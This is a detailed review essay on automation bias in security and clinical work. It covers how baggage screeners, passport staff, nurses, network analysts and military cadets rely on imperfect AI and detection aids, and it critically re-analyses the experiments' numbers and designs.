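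If an operator reasons well, their compliance with alerts should depend on positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct), and their reliance on the system when it gives no alert should depend on the share of unflagged items that are harmless. When threats are rare, the operator should therefore doubt nearly every alert and trust the system nearly every time it gives none. The airport screeners in the experiment by Huegli and colleagues behaved roughly as this reasoning predicts, but the result was poor security.

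The two effects partly overlap. In later experiments, false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, whereas misses affected only reliance. Lowering a detector's threshold to avoid misses may therefore make staff respond less to alerts and spend more time checking items the software has passed.

Participants in the drone experiments could see on their instruments when the aid had missed a failure, so they learned not to rely on the absence of an alert. Security staff probably don't get this feedback. A police officer, for example, has no way to learn that a wanted person walked past the camera unflagged. Misses by a security system may therefore produce none of the extra checking that Dixon and Wickens observed.

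Imperfect aids can still improve performance. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey gave participants in a multi-task flight simulation alarms that were between 68.75% and 93.75% reliable. On the task the alarms supported, every group with alarms did better than people working by hand, and the group with the most reliable alarms did best. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, tested 41 people who tracked a target and detected threats with an imperfect aid. Their compliance, reliance and scores all rose over the session, so people who follow a machine more as they get to know it may simply be learning when it is useful.

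### How large the effect is, and when it appears

*Automation bias: a systematic review* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) combined results from experiments on decision support, mainly in medicine. Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). If clinicians working alone got 20 cases in 100 wrong, they would get about 25 wrong when given wrong advice.

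That effect looks much smaller than Skitka's result, in which people with an aid missed the unannounced events nearly 14 times as often as people without one. Much of the difference comes from how often people err without an aid. Skitka's unaided students missed almost nothing, because a gauge in a red zone is easy to see, so almost every miss in the aided group was one that unaided students would have avoided. Medical images and symptoms are harder to interpret, so clinicians make many of the same mistakes without an aid. Security tasks range between these extremes, so applying a single multiplier for "automation bias" to all of them would be misleading.

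The difficulty of checking the machine's answer also helps to reconcile the 1993 experiments with later work. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found that automation bias can affect even people with a single task if verification is hard enough. Parasuraman's participants could check a gauge by looking at it, which may be why they monitored so well once they had nothing else to do. Reconstructing what an unfamiliar user did last night is a much more complex check. Relieving an analyst of other duties would help with it, but might not be enough.

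The experiment on correcting AI-labelled annotations suggests that the effort of rejecting the machine's answer matters, as well as the difficulty of judging it.

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies published between 2015 and 2025. They concluded that excessive trust and limited attention explain only part of automation bias. Professional expertise, knowledge of AI, the demands of verification and the complexity of the system's explanations also matter, and these factors interact. They warned that a poorly designed explanation can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced users. A simple ranking of causes is therefore unlikely, and an organisation that copies a successful interface from another workplace should test it with its own staff.

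### Workload and army aviators

The US Army has recently repeated parts of the early simulator work with professionals. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 army aviators who averaged about 2,190 flight hours. Each managed four tasks at once in four trials of about five minutes. They could switch on automation for any task at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance fell below a set level.

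Aviators were more likely to accept a prompt when they reported a higher workload. Their average workload rating was 20.8 when they accepted and 15.9 when they did not. Accepting was often sensible, because using automation for another 10% of the time was associated with a gain of about one point in task score, although it didn't make the work feel easier.

The result is consistent with understaffing making people more likely to accept a machine's suggestions, but the evidence is indirect. Prompts appeared when an aviator was already performing poorly, and the researchers did not assign people to accept or refuse them. Agreeing to switch on an autopilot-like function also differs from agreeing that a stranger's face matches one on a watchlist.

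Ranes and colleagues found no difference in how much aviators used automation that was 70% reliable and automation that was 90% reliable. The aviators' answers to trust questionnaires also did not predict how much they used it. With 17 people, the study could easily have missed real differences, and a five-minute trial gives little time to learn how reliable a system is. The gap that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported appeared only after about 20 minutes. In Skitka's study, however, questionnaire answers were related to performance: students who said the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors. Asking operators whether they trust the software may therefore not reveal whether they check it.

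### Good and bad AI advice in intensive care

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), written by the developers of joint activity testing, argues that averages can hide large failures. Joint activity testing measures how people and an AI system perform together on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly, and gives separate results for each type of case.

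In the researchers' latest experiment, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They did this with no AI help, with an AI prediction of the percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, with AI notes on the patient's vital signs, or with both the prediction and the notes. The researchers measured how well the ratings separated emergencies from other cases.

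Participants did 53% to 67% better than unaided when the AI's predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. A drop of 100% on this scale means that participants could no longer tell emergencies from other cases, and a larger drop means that they were more worried about the other cases than about the emergencies. The algorithm did badly on some cases that nurses handled easily alone, and its advice led them to misjudge those cases too. Adding notes to the predictions made no significant difference.

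The loss from the worst advice was much bigger than the gain from the best. But if an AI system gave only these two kinds of advice, the worst would have to make up roughly a third of cases before average performance fell below the unaided level. A hospital or police force that looked only at the average might therefore approve a system that occasionally makes its staff perform much worse than they would unaided. For rare and serious threats, separate figures for each kind of advice are far more informative than the average.

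The developers think the AI's advice changed how participants thought about a patient, and that participants could not reliably tell when it was wrong. They deny that participants were lazy or had knowingly handed the decision to the AI. If they are right, telling operators to take more care will achieve little, and full staffing cannot remove the problem. The experiment did not vary workload, so it cannot show whether tired or hurried nurses would have done even worse.

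A more accurate system can prevent many more mistakes than it causes. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, a reduction of more than nine mistakes per 100 cases. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes, or fewer than two per 100 cases, to automation bias.

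### From students and clinicians to security staff

None of these participants was doing security work, and most were students. Professional experience does not reliably protect against automation bias. Skitka mentions a companion study in which two-person crews of pilots also showed it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) found that wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, and that the least experienced followed them most. Mosier and colleagues, by contrast, found that more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. Certified airport screeners followed a detection aid more than students did. Professionals' error rates could therefore be higher or lower than students'.

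The frequency of failures is probably a more serious difference. Parasuraman's participants had 12 to 42 chances an hour to notice that the software had missed something. In the invented example, the software misses five threats a day across 100 operators, so each operator would face a missed threat about once every 20 working days and would probably not find out. Seeing software fail may be what keeps people checking it, and security staff almost never see it fail. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected in 1992 that complacency would cause trouble even with 99% to 100% reliable automation, but the highest reliability they tested was 87.5%.

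Operators in security work also have less reliable evidence to check the machine against. Skitka's participants had instruments that were never wrong, so anyone who followed the aid when it contradicted the instruments had clearly made a mistake. An X-ray of a packed bag may be ambiguous however long the screener looks, and a police officer may be comparing a watchlist photograph with a blurred face. On Lyell and Coiera's account, harder checks should increase reliance on the machine. They also make it harder to say that a particular operator relied on it too much.

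The effect of real consequences is less clear. A student loses nothing by missing a gauge, but an officer who stops the wrong person may face a complaint. That risk could make the officer check more carefully. It could equally encourage the officer to follow the software, if a supervisor more readily forgives a mistake that the software made first. Experiments on student volunteers can't show which effect is stronger, because that depends on how the employer treats each kind of mistake.

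## Experiments on baggage screening, face matching and alert triage

Airport screeners and passport officers have taken part in several experiments with tasks that resemble their daily work. These experiments give better evidence about security staff than those with students in flight simulators. There is less evidence on network analysts, and it is more recent.

### Why people miss rare threats

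People often miss rare threats even when they have no software to rely on. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked laboratory observers to look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. The observers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Wolfe and colleagues found the same pattern, known as the prevalence effect, in 2007 with realistic X-ray images of baggage. Observers missed 20% of targets when half the bags contained one, and 46% when only 2% did.

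The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019) reports that when targets are rare, people find fewer of them but also raise fewer false alarms, which signal detection theory describes as a stricter threshold. They also look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, likewise describes observers who demand more evidence and stop searching earlier.

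Older vigilance research studied brief signals that people could miss by looking away for a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) points out that a screening image stays in view until the person moves on. Observers who miss a rare target could often have looked for longer, so giving screeners more time would not necessarily prevent these misses. Some misses also seem to be hasty responses, since observers could catch their own mistakes when researchers let them correct their last answer.

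Trained staff show the prevalence effect too. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested officers who had recently qualified to work at US checkpoints. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the officers searched five sets of bags for guns, knives and bombs, and threats were scarce in every set except the fourth. The officers did better on that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where threats were scarce again. Practice may explain part of the improvement on the fifth set, since it came last.

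How rare each kind of threat is seems to matter, as well as how often threats appear overall. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that non-professional players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A screener who regularly sees guns might therefore still miss an unusual bomb. Airports insert test images of threats among real bags, which raises the overall rate, but this may do little to help screeners find kinds of threat that the test images leave out.

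### How screeners respond to explosives detection software

Detection software makes the prevalence of threats differ between flagged and unflagged images. In the experiment with bombs inside electronic devices, about a quarter of the flagged images contained a bomb, compared with 1.2% of the unflagged ones. Screeners might therefore search unflagged bags less thoroughly simply because so few contain bombs. Some unflagged images contained guns or knives, however, which brought the share with any threat to about 11%. Even so, some apparent over-reliance on the software could be an ordinary prevalence effect.

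Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger compared three simulated detectors in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (2020). Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2019) presented what appears to be the same experiment at a conference, with 118 screeners from an international airport, some of whom worked without a detector. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021) reports the detectors' settings and how often screeners accepted their alarms.

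| Simulated detector | Explosives flagged | Harmless bags flagged | Positive predictive value | Alarms accepted by screeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to machines then in use | 86% | 20% | 0.3 | 28% |
| Set to give fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 0.5 | 48% |
| Active for only a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 0.3 | 32% |

Screeners accepted alarms about as often as the alarms were correct. Psychologists call this probability matching, and it is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 30% of alarms are true and a screener accepts 30% of all alarms at random, the screener dismisses about 70% of the flagged explosives. The screeners in the experiment did better because they accepted true alarms more often than false ones.

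Screeners found between 79% and 88% of complete bombs, even with the detector that flagged only 21% of explosives, so they must have found most of the unflagged bombs themselves. Bare explosives were harder to find because they have no wires or detonator and often look like a harmless lump of organic material. With the detector that flagged 86% of explosives, screeners ignored about half of the correct alarms on bare explosives. They also cleared most of its false alarms, so they sent only slightly more harmless bags for a search than with the other detectors.

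The researchers recommend that airports tell screeners to send every flagged bag for a search when fewer than half of the detector's alarms are true (a positive predictive value below 0.5). Almost every checkpoint probably meets that condition. The first detector's figures imply that about 9% of the experiment's images contained explosives. At a real checkpoint the share is 1–2%, even counting inserted test images and covert tests. At 1.5%, only about 6% of the first detector's alarms would be true. With a newer machine that flags 80% of explosives and 5% of harmless bags, about 20% of alarms would be true. Real screeners therefore have more reason to doubt an alarm than the screeners in the experiment did.

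In the later experiment with electronic devices, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger also included a group that inspected devices in separate trays without software. Screeners with software found more bombs in trays than this group did, but their false alarm rate was nearly twice as high. Software and screeners together found about 54% of the bombs in trays and 39% of those inside packed bags, including bombs that only the screeners spotted. Of the bombs that the software had not flagged, screeners cleared 83% of those in notebook computers and 60% of those in other electronic items, such as kettles and speakerphones.

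In a more recent experiment, screeners found a much larger share of the bombs that the software missed. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 112 professional screeners and analysed the results of 99. Each judged 534 images, 64 of which contained a bomb. The software flagged 48 of the bombs, and screeners found between 90% and 93% of all 64. Even if they accepted every correct alarm, they must have found at least 60% of the 16 bombs that the software missed.

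The main reason is probably that the 2025 bombs were not inside electronic devices, so screeners could recognise the wires and detonators they had learned to look for. Bombs were also almost three times as common as in the earlier experiment, and 60% of alarms were correct, compared with 26% before. The results therefore don't show that screeners have become less dependent on software, though they do show that "screeners miss what the software misses" is too broad a conclusion.

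The 2025 experiment mainly concerned "miscues", alarms that frame a harmless object in a bag that contains a threat elsewhere. One group received false alarms only on harmless bags, another received only miscues, and a third received both. Screeners in the groups with miscues had a miss rate for knives about eight percentage points higher. Miscues appeared on no more than half of the knife images, so if they affected only those images, they raised the miss rate there by at least 16 points.

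The screeners knew that the red frame could mark the wrong place, and they recognised many of these errors. But a screener who correctly dismisses a frame may then stop searching and miss the knife beside it. An error log that records only whether screeners accepted false alarms would count this miss as a success.

Experience changes how much screeners gain from software. In *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (2018), experienced screeners could already find complete bombs without the software, which helped them only with bare explosives. It helped screeners with about a year's experience find more of both. An airport with high staff turnover might gain more from the software, but its new staff would also be less able to find bombs the software missed.

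Airports are now adding software that flags guns and knives as well. CASRA's *June 2025 experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025) describes an eye-tracking experiment on whether screeners search less carefully when such software misses a threat, but CASRA had not yet analysed the data. Until researchers publish results, it is uncertain how well findings about explosives detectors apply to this software.

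### Passport staff and the algorithm's candidate list

Searches of large face databases give the operator a different problem, because the software returns several people who all look like the person in the photograph. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested Australian passport staff on this task. The software searched a database of more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight most similar faces. Participants had 18 seconds to find another picture of the applicant among them or decide that there was none. Half the lists contained a true match, taken from the applicant's previous passport application.

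| Participants | Number | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who review candidate lists among other duties | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The passport reviewers checked an average of 60 candidate lists a day in their jobs, yet they did no better than people without training. Neither they nor the examiners performed better with more years of service. Individual scores among passport staff ranged from 20% to 85%, so White and colleagues recommend selecting staff by testing them on the task.

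The examiners did better because they chose the wrong person less often. They missed true matches on the list about as often as everyone else. White and colleagues could not tell whether training, feedback from colleagues or natural ability explained the difference. The size of the examiners' advantage is also uncertain because there were only seven of them.

The software made the task harder because it was good at finding lookalikes, and a database of a million faces contains many of them. In older experiments where researchers picked the alternatives from small collections, people made mistakes about 30% of the time. Passport photographs taken years apart also made the task harder. White and colleagues conclude that the whole system may be only half as accurate as tests of the software alone suggest.

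This experiment did not measure automation bias, because no group worked without the software and the list did not tell participants which candidate to choose. The 18-second limit also provides little evidence about time pressure, because students in a first experiment without a limit spent an average of only about ten seconds on each list. They were right less than half the time.

The share of true matches was also far higher than in real life. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. An officer checking 60 lists a day would see a fraud about once every seven working days. Participants wrongly picked someone from roughly half of the lists that had no match. An officer who did this at work would raise about 30 false suspicions a day. Staff presumably use a much stricter threshold, and so would miss more frauds than the experiment suggests.

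### When the screen already shows an answer

In live facial recognition, the officer sees a proposed match before judging the faces. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) tested how this kind of prompt affects judgment by labelling pairs of faces with a fictitious algorithm's answers. The labels were right for 60% of the pairs, wrong for 20% and gave no answer for the rest. People judged more accurately when the label was right and less accurately when it was wrong, even when told to ignore it. The researchers suspected that the labels drew attention away from the faces.

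Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested that explanation with 376 paid volunteers from Maryland, who were members of the public rather than identification staff. After excluding 33 people who misjudged pictures of celebrities, the researchers compared three groups. One group saw 12 pairs of faces without labels. The other two saw the same pairs labelled "same person" or "different people". One of these groups believed the labels came from a computer, and the other believed they came from another person. Everyone rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from absolutely certain that the faces showed different people to absolutely certain that they showed the same person.

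The labels shifted ratings by a full point, but volunteers who saw them could still tell matching pairs from non-matching pairs as well as volunteers who didn't. Howard and colleagues therefore argued that the labels changed how much similarity volunteers required before calling two faces a match, rather than making them pay less attention to the faces.

That shift matters most when people are unsure. Moving one point won't make someone who is absolutely certain that two people are different accept the match, but it may take someone from "not sure" to "somewhat certain" that the faces match. Live facial recognition shows officers only faces it has rated as similar, so the label always pushes them toward accepting a match. If officers are already looking carefully and the label has changed how much evidence they need to accept a match, asking them to look harder might do little.

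Volunteers said they trusted computers more than they trusted other people to identify someone, but labels from either source influenced them equally. A police officer who hears a colleague's decision first could therefore be just as biased as one who sees the software's answer. To correct the software's influence, a second officer would need to judge the faces before learning anyone else's answer.

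Howard's volunteers had no time limit and no other task, and the labels were wrong as often as they were right. Real software is far more accurate, so following it is often sensible. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that people followed the algorithm more when masks made the faces harder to match.

More recent work has tested people under conditions closer to those at a border or a busy station. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) reports that software helped people to detect rare impostors but could also bias their decisions. To do better together than either does alone, the person has to correct the software's mistakes and defer to it when their own judgement is wrong. If the software is right 95% of the time and an officer 80%, an officer who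 overrules the software at every disagreement reduces the team's accuracy to 80%. The few experiments on such teams suggest that people are not good at choosing when to defer.

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) provides the most direct evidence on understaffing. In the study, people relied more on the algorithm when they had less time. Earlier laboratory studies had linked automation bias to extra tasks, but this one varied the time available for each decision, which shrinks when a team has too few people for its alerts. Greater reliance can be reasonable if a hurried person is less accurate than the software, but it also makes operators less likely to catch the software's errors, which is what they are employed to do.

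Long shifts may add to the problem. Fysh and Bindemann cite experiments in which people became considerably worse at spotting mismatched faces over a single long session. A force that extends shifts to cover absences could therefore keep the same number of officers at the screen and still miss more mismatches.

### Analysts who triage alerts with AI

The largest claimed benefit in network security comes from Microsoft's test of its own product. Bono (2025), a Microsoft employee, evaluated the company's Security Copilot Phishing Triage Agent in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. The agent examines suspicious emails that employees have reported. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as a control group, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate.

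Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a customer testimonial, but the first figure may not reflect better judgement, because the agent also sorts the queue. If ten of 100 reported emails are malicious and an analyst has time to read 20, the analyst will find two malicious emails on average when the order is random. If the agent puts all ten at the top, the analyst will find ten, a fivefold increase without any improvement in judgement. That helps an understaffed team, but only if the agent ranks the emails correctly.

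If the 77% accuracy figure is a relative increase in the share of correct verdicts, the control group was right at most about 56% of the time. A team with more accurate analysts would have less room to improve.

Bono reports that analysts with the agent spent 53% more time on malicious emails and did not tend to accept its "malicious" verdicts uncritically. This is encouraging evidence about commission errors, but it does not show what happens to a malicious email that the agent labels harmless. Such an email would move down the queue, and analysts who spend more time on the emails at the top have less time to reach it. A buyer should ask for the detection rate on those emails before using the agent to justify a smaller team.

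In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), participants triaged a mixture of real and false alerts, with AI recommendations accompanied by four styles of explanation. The researchers measured accuracy and trust, and logged every time a participant changed their initial judgement after reading the explanation. This log can isolate automation bias, but only if harmful changes from right to wrong are counted separately from the corrections the software is meant to produce. Some of the false alerts were synthetic, which may have made them easier or harder to recognise than the routine oddities of a real network.

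A better test would mix wrong AI verdicts with correct ones and measure analysts' accuracy on each, as researchers have done with nurses. Few such studies cover network alerts. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports little research on how confidence scores and similar signals affect analysts' decisions to escalate an alert, especially where one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. There is therefore little independent evidence that analysts reliably catch their AI system's mistakes.

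Field research helps to explain why checking is difficult, but it can't fill this gap. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) studies a large university's security operations centre over about 14 months, during which analysts, most of them students, used an AI companion on live work. To decide whether an alert was harmless, they had to combine formal procedures with knowledge of the university's systems, users and recurring alerts. A new analyst may know how to query a log but not know that a certain professor connects from abroad every summer.

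### How the three tasks differ

A safeguard that works at a checkpoint may fail in a police van or a network-security team, partly because these settings differ in how rare targets are, how the AI's output is checked and how much feedback staff get.

| | Cabin baggage | Face matching | Network alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| How rare the target is | Explosives appear in 1–2% of images, nearly all of them tests | About one passport application in 400 is fraudulent, by one estimate | Varies by network; Axelsson's example had two hostile events in 100,000 |
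| How to check independently | Open the bag or test it for traces of explosive | Compare the faces again, or establish the person's identity by other means | Search other records and ask people who know the system |
| What the operator learns afterwards | The result of a test image or a search, but not a real threat that got through | Often whether a stopped person was the right one, but seldom whether a dismissed match was correct | Perhaps the result of an escalated alert, but seldom the truth about a closed one |

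Automatic referral works well at airports because a bag search can establish whether a bag holds a prohibited item without relying on the screener's eyesight or the software. In face matching, a second look at two photographs may leave an officer just as uncertain, and establishing someone's identity usually means stopping them. Analysts can investigate network alerts the most thoroughly, but this can take far longer than a bag search. Time pressure should therefore do the most harm in alert triage, where researchers have measured its effects least.

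In all three tasks, operators hear about false alerts they acted on far more often than about real threats they dismissed, which probably encourages them to demand more evidence before acting. Baggage screening partly solves this by inserting test images. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that these images give screeners regular feedback, which real threats are too rare to provide.

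### Why omission errors are harder to count

Omission errors are harder to find than commission errors, which begin with an alert and so leave a record that someone can review. An omission error leaves no alert, and the missed threat looks like any of thousands of other bags, passers-by or log entries. To find these errors, researchers have to know in advance where the threats are, which usually means planting them.

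Experiments that plant threats at a realistic rate take a long time. If explosives appear in 1.5% of images and the software flags 86% of them, only about two images in 1,000 will contain an explosive that the software missed. To give one screener 20 chances to make an omission error, an experimenter would need about 9,500 images, or nearly 40 hours of work at 15 seconds each. The same images would produce about 1,900 false alarms, each a chance to make a commission error.

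Researchers therefore use more threats than staff would meet at work, but the numbers are still small. In the experiment with electronic devices, each screener saw 34 false alarms but only four unflagged bombs, so one decision changed an individual's omission rate by 25 percentage points. The 2025 experiment had 16 unflagged bombs per screener, but only by putting bombs in 12% of the images, which should have made them easier to find because of the prevalence effect. An experiment that fits into a working day can rarely keep threats realistically rare and still include enough of them to measure omission rates precisely.

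The cause of an omission is also harder to establish. Participants may miss a target because they trust the software or because they are used to finding nothing. To tell which, researchers need another group to search the same images unaided, which adds to the cost of an already large experiment.

Outside the laboratory, the people affected by commission errors can also report them. A passenger can complain about a search, and a wrongful arrest may lead to a lawsuit, but nobody complains when a wanted man walks past a camera unnoticed. White and colleagues suggested that passport offices insert known matches into candidate lists to measure how many their staff miss. Police forces could similarly put volunteers on a watchlist, and network-security teams could simulate attacks, but both would also need to include cases that the software fails to flag.

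## Survey experiments on target identification by cadets and the public

Experiments on military target identification are scarcer than those on baggage or faces, and the largest one tested ordinary adults. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an aircraft-identification experiment with about 9,000 people in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public is a fair substitute for soldiers in this task because it requires no specialist knowledge and fairly junior personnel would do it. The figures below come from the preprint; *International Studies Quarterly* published the final version in 2024.

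### The aircraft task

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They first did five practice rounds with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. Ten real rounds followed, five easier and five harder, with a limit of ten or seven seconds. The harder rounds hid one of the three features completely.

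After the participant's first answer, a "team member" usually gave advice, and the participant could keep the answer or switch. The adviser varied at random from round to round between an AI algorithm and a human analyst. The survey described some advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and others as still being tested and trained. In one round in nine, on average, the participant received no advice and the first answer stood.

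The researchers also chose at random whether the advice was correct, so even an extensively tested adviser was right only about half the time, which participants had no way to know.

Every participant committed to an answer before seeing the advice, so the task can isolate automation bias. In live facial recognition, the officer sees the proposed match first and may never form an independent view, so error rates could be higher there than in this task.

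### Reliance and knowledge of AI

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. They switched most often when the advice came from a fully tested human analyst. When the adviser was still in training, they switched more often for the AI than for the human. They switched after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds, but difficulty combined the time limit with how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the increase can't be attributed to time pressure alone.

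Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people learned more about it. They based this on the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. To test the idea, they combined measures of each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into an index from 0 to 1. In their statistical model, people with the lowest score switched to the AI's answer 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% before falling to 16% for those with the highest score.

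The data support the rise in reliance better than the fall. The model's published coefficients put the peak at a score of about 0.42, but three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. The model's estimate falls to 16% only at a score of 1, and nobody scored above 0.9, where the estimate is about 19%. Only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly. The raw averages also rise and fall, with an earlier peak at around 0.2, so some curve of this kind probably exists, but how much real experts rely on AI is largely guesswork.

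Switching is also a poor measure of over-reliance because it includes both corrected mistakes and right answers abandoned on bad advice. If experts switch less, they may be catching more of the AI's errors or rejecting more of its good advice. In a further analysis that separated the two kinds of switch, the share that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased among people who had done badly in practice. This result is more useful for selecting or training operators, though it doesn't show that teaching people about AI would produce the same improvement.

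### West Point cadets compared with young adults

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

They looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds, where a participant could check the advice against the picture.

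| | Cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched from a right answer to wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The cadets made commission errors less than half as often as the public. Kahn and colleagues also ran a regression to adjust for differences in age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and AI background. It gives much higher rates than the table, 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, because it includes only rounds with wrong advice. The table also counts rounds with correct advice, in which nobody could make a commission error. About half the advice was wrong, so the cadets made their 20 errors in roughly 258 rounds with wrong advice, or 7.8%, and the public made 143 in roughly 796, or 18.0%. The adjustments therefore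 changed the rates very little.

The higher figures are the relevant ones for a police force or an army, because they estimate how often an operator will give way to the machine when it is wrong. Even these figures understate the problem, because they include rounds in which the person's first answer was already wrong and so could not be changed from right to wrong.

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence is weaker than the simple comparison suggests, because that comparison treats every round as independent even though most people contributed more than one. In the regression, which accounts for this, the gap is statistically significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level.

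### The measure of rejected advice

The figures of 44.4% and 45.1% almost certainly overstate how often the two groups rejected the AI's correct advice. Kahn and colleagues count advice as followed only when the participant switched to it, but their totals of 516 and 1,592 rounds are close to the number of all easier rounds in which an AI would have given advice, including those where it agreed with the participant. If the totals include those rounds, a cadet who correctly called an aircraft hostile, saw that the AI agreed and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

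The cadets' practice scores support this interpretation. The cadets received correct advice in about 258 easier rounds, and the study counts 229 of these as rejections. If every rejection had been a real disagreement, the cadets' first answers would have been wrong in at least 89% of the 258 rounds. In the practice rounds, their answers were wrong 23% of the time.

Subtraction gives a rough estimate of how often participants switched to correct advice: about 29 of 258 rounds (11%) for cadets and about 78 of 796 (10%) for the public. The researchers had predicted that cadets would show less algorithm aversion and took the near-equal percentages as evidence against this. Their prediction may still have been right, because the cadets probably had fewer mistakes to correct. If they made half as many, they accepted help about twice as often when they needed it. The estimate assumes that exactly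 half the advice was correct, and with so few cadets the 29 could easily be ten too high or too low.

A better measure would count only rounds in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Even then, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, people may keep their first answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the algorithm.

### Whether education explains the gap

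Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching on AI and high-stakes decisions makes cadets better at judging when to rely on AI, though they say they cannot prove this. Their guess is reasonable, but the study offers several other explanations that are at least as good.

The most obvious difference between the cadets and the public is skill at the task. Guessing between two answers gives 50% accuracy, so the public's practice score of 52% suggests that many of them couldn't tell the aircraft apart or weren't trying. Someone who is guessing has no good reason to stick with their own answer over that of an algorithm said to be extensively tested, whereas cadets who could read the wing shapes did. The two groups could therefore make different errors even if they had the same attitude to AI.

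The gap between cadets and the public remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores. Practice scores also showed no clear relationship with commission errors, which is evidence against the skill explanation. However, five two-answer questions are a poor measure of skill, since someone who guesses every time has a 19% chance of getting at least four right. In the full nine-country survey, people with perfect practice scores switched answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got nothing right. Skill probably explains some of the gap, but these data don't show how much.

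The same regression showed no relationship between AI background and commission errors. If knowledge of AI had protected the cadets, those who knew more should have made fewer errors. The cadets averaged 0.41 on the index, well above the young public's 0.25, and Kahn and colleagues take this to mean that the cadets had moved past the overconfident stage. That fits the raw averages in the earlier survey, where reliance peaked at around 0.2, but on the fitted curve reliance peaks almost exactly at the average cadet's score. The researchers also weighted the index differently in the two studies, so the comparison is weak evidence for or against their interpretation.

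Another difficulty is that all the public respondents answered in 2022 and all the cadets in 2025, and AI tools became much more common in between. The researchers reply that identifying an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person still knows little about AI. The first point is sound. The second is less convincing, because people may have learned from ordinary use that AI makes plausible mistakes, without learning how it works. Because the two groups answered in different years, no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of the year from the effect of the group.

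The cadets were also volunteers. The course director invited 529 people taking a compulsory international relations course, and 45% completed the survey for a very small amount of course credit. Those who took part may have been more careful than those who didn't. The cadets also differed from the comparison group, which was drawn from the public in nine countries. Among the cadets, 72% were men, compared with 43% of the public, and 59% were studying science or engineering, compared with 36%.

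The study gives decent evidence that these cadets made fewer commission errors on this task. Because it did not assign AI training at random, it gives very little evidence about which part of their education, if any, was responsible. A trial that taught some cadets, chosen at random, about automation bias and postponed the course for the others would come much closer to answering that question.

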